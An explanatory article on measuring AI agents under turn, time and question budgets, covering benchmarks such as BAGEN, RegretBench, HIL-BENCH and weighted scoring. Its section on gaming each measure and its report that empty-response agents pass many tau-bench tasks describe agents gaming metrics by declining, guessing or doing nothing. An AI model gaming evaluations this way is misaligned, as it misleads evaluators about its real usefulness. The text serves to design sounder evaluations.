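*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and warehouse management with no budget limit. It then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to estimate how much more of the budget it would need, or declare the task impossible. This tests whether a model can forecast its own budget use, not how it behaves under a limit.

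Every model's forecasts were too optimistic in every environment. In runs that failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and switched to calling it infeasible mainly in the last fifth. How well a model did a task was also a poor guide to how well it forecast it. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often at web research, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better estimates of how much more of the budget it would need.

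Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model declared it impossible:

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
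| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of turns, not runs, at which a model wrongly gave up on a run that later succeeded. Stopping at the first alarm would have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if the tokens saved are worth more than the successes lost. Stopping early would have saved almost no tokens on web research, where most runs ended within a few turns.

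On the box puzzles, fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether an attempt would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the amount still needed was harder. Even after further training, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so an agent trained to budget for puzzles probably won't budget well for meetings.

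### Spending one budget on six problems

A turn used on one problem may leave one fewer for another. To test whether models take this into account, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, gave them six problems at once in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model normally used. In the version with tools, the software counted actions and showed the agent how many it had left.

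The researchers also ran every problem separately at different budgets and worked out which division of the total budget would have solved the most problems. That division matched or beat the model's own result in all 72 comparisons. With tools and the tight budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 of the six reasoning problems, while the best division would have solved 4.92. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best division in mathematics, at 4.46.

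The best division of the budget relies on hindsight, so no agent could be expected to reach it consistently. An equal split also beat several models' own choices when they had no tools and a budget of 80%. Its score relied on hindsight too, because a problem counted as solved if any separate attempt had succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

The models' behaviour is better evidence of poor budgeting. The problems came in random order, but without tools every model did worse on the sixth than on the first at both budgets, because they used up their budget on whatever came first. With tools, four models changed their strategy in response to new evidence in only 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, and Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did, even though the remaining balance was displayed.

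Under the tight budget, agents missed some problems that the best division of actions would have solved. The most common reason was usually that they had spent their actions on other problems, which explained 66% of these misses for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3. Under the looser budget, agents more often made some progress on a problem and then dropped it.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple remedy on three models. They made the agent look briefly at every problem before taking a second action that counts against its budget on any of them. All three models improved at programming, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 problems solved to 4.10. In mathematics and reasoning, scores fell in four of six cases. Running code gives clear feedback on whether more work will help, while a brief look at a mathematics problem may reveal very little. The first look also uses some of the budget, so it is worthwhile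 only if the result can change what the agent does next.

### Mentioning the deadline once

Many tests state the limit at the start and never mention it again. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) examines how this affects negotiations over a job offer. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on matters such as salary and start date. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at an ordinary pace.

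Two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were told the time limit only once, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when every message came with the number of seconds left. The countdown changed when the agents stopped bargaining. Their offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the odds of accepting an offer of a given value were more than six times higher with the countdown.

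The same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a time in seconds. This is encouraging for tests with turn budgets, because an agent can count turns in the conversation but has no clock. The result may not hold for limits of 100 or 200 turns, where counting is harder.

A later set of runs tested whether agents simply needed reminding of the original limit:

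| Deals reached | Limit stated once | Limit repeated every turn | Time left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, but knowing the time left helped all three much more. For GPT-5.1, a reminder every turn to act urgently, without any number, worked even better. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty was turning a number into a decision. Telling agents to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1 from 1.7% to 35.7%, higher than with the countdown, but made GPT-5-mini slightly worse.

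The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely reached a deal under any condition. Sehgal and colleagues also note that they did not compare the models with people, so people who hear a deadline only once might fail too.

### Capping questions instead of turns

A designer can also limit questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per task. The prompt includes the budget, and once the agent reaches this limit, the software blocks further questions and the agent has to continue without asking. Messages that the task's policy requires, such as identity checks, don't count toward it.

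The researchers also measured how much effort each question takes from the user. Every question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already answered it. A language-model judge sets both additions. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and picked one as taking more effort, their choice matched this measure 75% of the time.

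Eight models served simulated customers in shopping, retail, airline and telecom tasks. The table gives averages on scales from 0 to 100:

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Value of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information check | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Cap of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
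| Cap, plus a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The cap more than halved the attention required of users and lowered reward by 4.7 points. That is a loss of about 0.3 points of reward for each point of attention saved, so the cap is worthwhile for users who value a point of attention more than that. In the last row, the agent also checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has already said. This check saved a further 1.7 points of attention and lowered reward by another 0.8 points, a somewhat worse rate.

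The value-of-information check lowered the reward, didn't reduce the attention cost, and let through questions that the judge considered less valuable. This was only a partial test of the rule, because the check compared the cost of asking with how much the agent would learn about the user's needs, rather than with how much the result would improve. An agent can learn a lot from an answer that doesn't change what it does. Still, a rule that works in a guessing game with a fixed list of animals may be much harder to apply in customer service.

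Without a cap, these agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, too few to use up a limit of 30 turns. The cap therefore mainly saves the user time. It would also make an agent prone to clarification exhaustion stop asking while it still has turns left.

### Countdowns and extensions for coding agents

Gao and Peng (2026) combined a turn limit with a countdown in *More with Less*. They ran three models from 2025 on 100 software-repair tasks, first with no limit and then with limits based on how many turns each model had used. Each model response counted as one turn, after which the software showed the agent how many turns remained.

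A turn limit that three-quarters of the unlimited runs had finished within (the 75th percentile) cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the number of tasks solved. Costs fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also solved slightly more tasks than it had without a limit. Its unlimited runs had a median of 28.5 turns but a mean of 39, so a few very long runs accounted for much of the cost. When the limit was set at the 25th percentile, which was only 19 turns for Gemini, Gemini's success rate collapsed, while the rates for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined more gradually.

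The researchers then started agents with a low turn limit and extended it once if they ran out. The agents solved about as many tasks as they did when given the higher limit from the start, and cost 12% to 24% less to run, probably because they finished easy tasks within the first limit and needed the extra turns only for harder ones.

An extension is a sensible compromise when a higher limit lets some agents succeed but not others. An evaluator could allow the extra turns only for lookups and bookings, so that the assistant can't use them to ask more questions. Gao and Peng always used the limit and the countdown together, so it's unclear how much the countdown contributed to their savings.

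### What if the agent's estimates are wrong?

One objection to the rule is that agents are bad at estimating the probabilities and costs it needs, so it can't give good decisions. In the factual-question task used by Ding and colleagues, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Overconfidence does the most damage. Suppose the meeting assistant assigns 95% probability to its guess at the date, but such guesses are right only 60% of the time. It estimates the value of a question at 0.075 when the true value is 0.6, so it doesn't ask if the penalty for asking is 0.2. Each such decision loses 0.4 on average. An underconfident assistant asks about things it could safely have assumed.

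Small errors matter much less. When the agent chooses wrongly between asking and acting, it loses the difference between the question's true value and its true cost. A slightly wrong estimate changes the decision only when those two are close, so the loss is small. With three equally likely dates, any estimate of the cost below 1 leads to the same choice.

Large errors in a model's stated confidence can also be corrected if there are records of its past performance. Ding and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence with how often it had been right on a separate set of questions, then adjusted the confidence to match. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. The adjustment needs outcomes from similar tasks. An assistant that has booked thousands of meetings would have them, but an assistant handling a new kind of request would not.

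They also tested how bad the estimates could get before they stopped helping. In this task, an agent had to read a data file whose format it could guess from the filename or test at a cost:

| Format estimates given to the agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from past files | 0.269 |
| Same, with many of them scrambled | 0.251 |
| All formats equally likely | 0.251 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.203 |

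An agent trained without estimates earned 0.259, and only good estimates improved on that. Scrambled or uninformative estimates did slightly worse, and confidently wrong ones did much worse.

The policy for sharing one person's attention held up better. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong figures for the person's availability or for the chance that a search would succeed, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, though in the worst case it was about 10% higher. These were simulations in which everything else in the model was correct.

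By contrast, the agent doesn't have to estimate how much a question burdens the user. A user can tell the assistant not to interrupt, and a designer can set a penalty for questions from studies of what people mind, such as the ride-booking comparison in which an extra message counted about twice as much as an extra tool call. The penalty will be wrong for some users, but the designer can state it openly and change it.

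Where there are no reliable probabilities, capping questions and reserving turns to finish the task is probably safer than a calculation. But a cap doesn't adjust for the stakes. An assistant limited to two questions can't ask a third, whether it is about to save a draft or pay a £4,000 invoice.

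## Reporting success, turns and waste together

An evaluator who has measured success, turns and wasted executions can add them into one weighted score, combine them in a ratio or a harmonic mean, or publish them side by side. The method can decide which agent looks better. Agents A and B, the invented meeting assistants, swap places several times:

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
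| Weighted score, 0.3 per wasted execution | 0.476 | 0.330 | A |
| Weighted score, 0.05 per wasted execution | 0.476 | 0.505 | B |
| Turns per success | 10.3 | 5.0 | B |
| Harmonic mean of success rate and share of executions not wasted | 0.75 | 0.52 | A |

### One weighted score

A weighted score starts from the success rate and subtracts a price for each turn and each wasted execution:

score = S − aT − cW

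S is the success rate, T is the mean number of turns over all episodes, and W is the number of wasted executions per episode. Agents A and B both have an S of 0.6. A averages 6.2 turns and no wasted executions, while B averages 3.0 turns and 0.7 wasted executions.

With a penalty of 0.02 per turn, A scores 0.6 − 0.124 = 0.476. B scores 0.54 − 0.7c, which is 0.33 if c is 0.3 and 0.505 if c is 0.05. The two tie when c is 0.064/0.7, or about 0.09, which is about 4.6 times the penalty per turn. They tied at the same ratio in the first comparison of these agents.

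The weights therefore depend on the agent's purpose, such as drafting a private calendar or sending real invitations, and on its setting. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that listing several possible answers instead of asking a question is cumbersome on a small screen or by voice.

It is hard to judge whether 0.3 is a sensible price just by looking at it. A better check is to work out what behaviour it rewards. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a rule for a model that can either answer a question or refuse. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses C. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it should answer when

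p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

Suppose the meeting assistant can't ask any more questions, a correct booking scores 1, and not booking scores 0. Ignoring turns, a penalty of 0.3 for a wrong booking makes booking worthwhile whenever the assistant is more than 0.3/1.3, or 23%, sure of the details. That penalty is stricter than 0.05 but still rewards a lot of guessing. A designer who wants the assistant to book only when it is more than 80% sure needs a penalty of 4.

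UtilityBench also gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, based on language models' comparisons of how harmful the mistakes would be. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest share among 20 models, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 61.7% correctly. But Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.823 against 0.730. It withheld an answer on 91.9% of the questions that a model should refuse or query, compared with 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

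Weights also matter on real leaderboards. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that counting cost as well as success changed which system came out ahead on τ²-bench.

Some rankings are less sensitive to the choice of weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places under the two other sets of weights it tried. The ranking of A and B is more sensitive because each is clearly better at one thing.

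### RegretBench, a score for whole conversations

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a weighted score to clarifying questions. Its benchmark, RegretBench, starts each conversation with an ambiguous request such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", since several forts have that name. The software holds a list of possible meanings, called hidden intents, one of which is what the simulated user wants.

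The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. The software matches each question to a detail that would separate the possible meanings, such as the country. A question that matches no such detail counts as unsupported. The reward for a conversation is

R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model ends on the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is the number of tokens the model writes, multiplied by a fixed price. P adds up the model's penalties, both for its own faults, such as unsupported questions and needless questions after the meaning is clear, and for some of the user's, such as vague or contradictory replies.

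Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of meanings and details:

regret = R_ref − R

normalised regret = (R_ref − R) / max(R_ref − R_base, ε)

R_base is the best reward available from answering immediately, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A normalised regret of 0 means the agent matched the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 means it did worse. The planner is a strong reference within the benchmark, but it doesn't represent the best possible conversation.

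Results for five of the models, with a cooperative simulated user, were:

| Model | Success | Questions | Token cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

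Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 succeeded almost equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and earned a much lower reward. Its normalised regret of 0.97 means that, at these deduction rates, its questions added barely more reward than they took away. Gemini succeeded more often than GPT 4.1, but larger deductions and penalties cancelled out the advantage.

K2Think succeeded slightly more often than DeepSeek but had by far the worst reward. Its token cost was 40 times GPT 4.1's, although it asked only 3.4 times as many questions, so most of the difference came from how much it wrote. RegretBench penalizes tokens but doesn't directly penalize turns, so the question count is a better measure of how an agent would use a turn budget.

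The benchmark's closest measure to clarification exhaustion is the forced-answer rate, the share of conversations in which the model reaches the question limit without answering and the software forces it to choose. Ta and colleagues define this rate but don't report it for each model. K2Think averaged 4.08 questions with a limit of five, so it must have asked all five in at least 8% of conversations, but we don't know how often it then had to be forced to answer.

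A few of the published penalties also appear to have misplaced decimal points. For example, GPT 5.4 Nano's penalty is listed as 0.7607, which would make its reward negative, while 0.07607 gives the reported reward of 0.484.

When the simulated user became contradictory, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate barely changed, falling from 77.5% to 76.9%. But the model asked more questions per conversation (2.47, up from 1.63), and its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49. In this case, the reward reflected a burden on the user that the success rate did not.

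Adding one example of a good conversation to Qwen 3.5 Flash's prompt lowered its success rate from 71.1% to 69.3% but raised its reward from 0.566 to 0.571. Whether this is an improvement depends entirely on the weights used in the reward. Ta and colleagues note that high-stakes uses may need different weights, because an extra confirmation can matter more than keeping the conversation short. RegretBench has no bookings or payments, so its reward doesn't cover wasted executions.

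### Ratios that reward easy work

A ratio seems to avoid the need to choose weights. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses Cost@Success, the mean cost of an episode divided by the success rate. Measured in turns, Cost@Success is 10.3 for A and 5.0 for B.

But when turns are divided by successes, halving the success rate has the same effect as doubling the turns. Suppose Agent C books the 30 easiest requests in 2 turns each and turns down the other 70 with a single message each. It uses 130 turns for 30 successes, or 4.3 turns per success. C therefore scores better than B, although it helps half as many users. Gain per question, the ratio reported for LHAW, can likewise be higher for an agent that asks one easy question than for one that asks everything it needs to.

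The same paper reports Pass@Budget, the success rate among episodes that used no more than the median number of tokens. If we count turns instead of tokens, the median across A's and B's 200 episodes is 4. Only 20 of A's episodes finished within 4 turns and all succeeded, so A's Pass@Budget is 100%. All of B's episodes finished within 4 turns and 60 succeeded, so B's is 60%. But a user who can wait only 4 turns would be much better off with B, which books 60 meetings, compared with A's 20. Pass@Budget is misleading here because its denominator excludes long episodes, which include all of A's failures.

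### Ask-F1 and what it leaves out

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's questions with a harmonic mean, which combines two rates and stays low if either one is low. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five "blockers", necessary facts that are missing, vague or contradicted. Many become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which supplies a fact only if the question targets a blocker.

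precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, and the rest resolve none. The agent's recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. A simple average of the two rates would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with four questions, its Ask-F1 would be 89%.

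Ask-F1 measures whether an agent finds the gaps and asks about them precisely. It doesn't account for turn limits or executions, so an agent could score 100% by asking five perfect questions even if it did nothing with the answers.

Ask-F1 can also miss clarification exhaustion. Precision is calculated over questions and recall over blockers, so by the published formula a second relevant question about the same blocker doesn't lower the score. If the meeting assistant learns the day, the length and the attendees, then keeps asking for them in other words until it runs out of turns, its Ask-F1 is 100% because every question targets a real gap, but its success is zero.

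On the paper's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest of four models on question-asking (an Ask-F1 of 28.2%) but solved the most tasks in three attempts (12%). GPT-5.4-Pro had an Ask-F1 of 37.9% and solved 2%. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, many of them irrelevant, while GPT-5.4-Pro asked 1.8.

Elfeki and colleagues examined 30 runs on the database tasks in which Claude could ask questions but failed in its use of tools. In 70% of them, it never made the critical tool call. Agents with this fault usually kept exploring until they ran out of steps. Ask-F1 can't detect this pattern.

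Newer models score far higher on the benchmark. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard gives each model a single unlabeled score. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so the score is probably a task success rate. Without Ask-F1 beside it, a reader can't tell how many questions the newer models needed.

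### How to game each measure

Any single measure has a cheap way to improve it. Consider three deliberately bad assistants, each given 100 booking requests and a limit of 8 turns:

| Assistant | Success | Mean turns | Wasted executions | Score at c = 0.05 | Score at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at once | 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Guesses, books and confirms | 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
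| Asks until the limit | 0% | 8 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The agent that declines wastes no actions and takes the fewest turns. The agent that guesses takes fewer turns than A or B, and the agent that never stops asking makes no wrong bookings. Combining the measures reveals the weaknesses of all three, since none comes close to A or B on the weighted score with either set of weights.

A badly chosen penalty can bring the problem back. If the penalty for each wasted execution is above 0.8, B scores below the assistant that declines everything, even though B books 60 meetings. Training on such a score could teach an agent to stop acting, much as rewarding fewer tool calls did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

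*GroundEval* (2026), a scoring system for agents, penalizes rule violations by multiplying the combined score by a factor rather than subtracting from it. An agent that breaks the rules half the time keeps only a quarter of its combined score, so a high rate of correct answers can't make up for the violations. The software also reports the score before the penalty, so a reader can tell whether a low score came from wrong answers or broken rules.

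An agent canTherefore raise its success rate on some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent that does nothing also passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Evaluators can guard against this by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score.

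### A minimum report

A short table is enough to compare two agents. For A and B, we assume that neither agent knew the limit, that questions made up more than half the turns in 28 of A's 40 cut-off episodes, and that B made at most one wrong booking per episode. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | 8, agent not told | 8, agent not told |
| Success | 60% (50–69%) | 60% (50–69%) |
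| Mean turns, all episodes | 6.2 (5.9–6.5) | 3.0 (2.9–3.1) |
| Cut off at the limit | 40% (31–50%) | 0% (0–4%) |
| Cut off while asking | 28% (20–38%) | 0% (0–4%) |
| Wasted executions per episode, corrected by the agent | 0 (0–0.04) | 0.30 (0.22–0.40) |
| Wasted executions per episode, left for the user to fix | 0 (0–0.04) | 0.40 (0.31–0.50) |
| Wasted executions per episode, impossible to undo | 0 (0–0.04) | 0 (0–0.04) |
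| Success with a limit of 4 turns | 20% (13–29%) | 60% (50–69%) |
| Success with a limit of 12 turns | 90% (83–94%) | 60% (50–69%) |

#### How the episode ended

The cut-off rows depend on accurate records of how each episode ended. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, and the leaderboard recorded those episodes as failures. They made up about half of its total. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the gap disappeared. A report should therefore count ungraded episodes separately from failures.

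It also helps to give the share of the budget an agent had used when it stopped by itself. In *WorldLeague*, the robot test described earlier, the model Jev had used a median of only 15% of its budget when it wrongly declared a task finished.

#### More than one limit

If the agent doesn't know its turn limit, an evaluator can use one set of runs with a 12-turn limit to get the results for every lower limit, by cutting the logs off at earlier turns. An agent that knows the limit may behave differently under each one, so the evaluator needs separate runs for each limit.

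*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at three budgets to see whether it took the budget into account. The tightest budget was too small for the more expensive way to solve the task, so an agent that ignored the budget would exceed it. In another part of the benchmark, every run stayed under the cap, so success under the budget was the same as correctness and couldn't show whether the agent was budgeting.

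#### Uncertainty

With 100 episodes each, the weighted scores don't settle which agent is better. B leads by 0.029 when the penalty per wasted execution is 0.05, and A leads by 0.146 when it is 0.3. The margin of error on the difference is roughly ±0.15 in both cases if the episodes are independent. The difference in wasted executions per episode, 0 for A and 0.7 for B, is far too large to be chance. This is a good reason to publish the score's components even when the score is the main result.

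Published rankings have the same problem. Huang compared every pair among the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner when he tested each pair separately, and none did after he corrected for making 45 comparisons.

An unclear difference is not evidence that two agents are equal, either. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that only 4.8% of pairs on SWE-bench had accuracy differences that could confidently be placed within ten percentage points. A and B have identical success rates in this sample, but their true rates could differ by as much as 14 points.

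### When a single score is useful

Choosing an assistant for a company or ranking entries on a leaderboard requires a single score that combines success, turns and waste. Announcing the weights before the test also makes it harder for a developer to advertise whichever measure looks best.

Training is the strongest case, because reinforcement learning needs a reward that scores each attempt. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based on the two components of Ask-F1. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Both its Ask-F1 and its success rate rose on tasks held back from training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

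That reward still depends on a choice about how to value people's time. In a task with five blockers, finding one adds 0.5 (0.3 for the question and 0.2 for coverage), and five useless questions subtract 0.5. An agent could therefore ask five useless questions for every useful one without a net loss, though few colleagues would tolerate that. The reward also has no term for finishing the task or for the number of turns.

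The main argument against a single score is that it can hide rare disasters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure twelve aspects of reliability and combine most of them into an overall average. Their safety score is 1 minus the rate of rule violations multiplied by their severity, which is weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a catastrophic violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. For this reason, they leave safety out of the overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. For a meeting assistant, that could mean rejecting any version that makes an irreversible payment to the wrong supplier, however well it scores otherwise.

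A single score also imposes one set of priorities on every reader. If the score is a weighted sum, readers who have the average of each part can recalculate it with their own weights, but they can't recover those averages from the total alone. Publishing a table of the averages takes little work once the evaluator has the logs. The score can go below the table, along with the weights used and the point at which changing them would reorder the agents.

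For A and B, that note would read, "With a limit of 8 turns and a penalty of 0.02 per turn, A leads if the penalty for a wasted execution is more than 0.09." The note needs to include the limit as well as the penalties because, with a limit of 12 turns, A scores at least 0.744 and B at most 0.54, so A leads whatever the penalty for a wasted execution.
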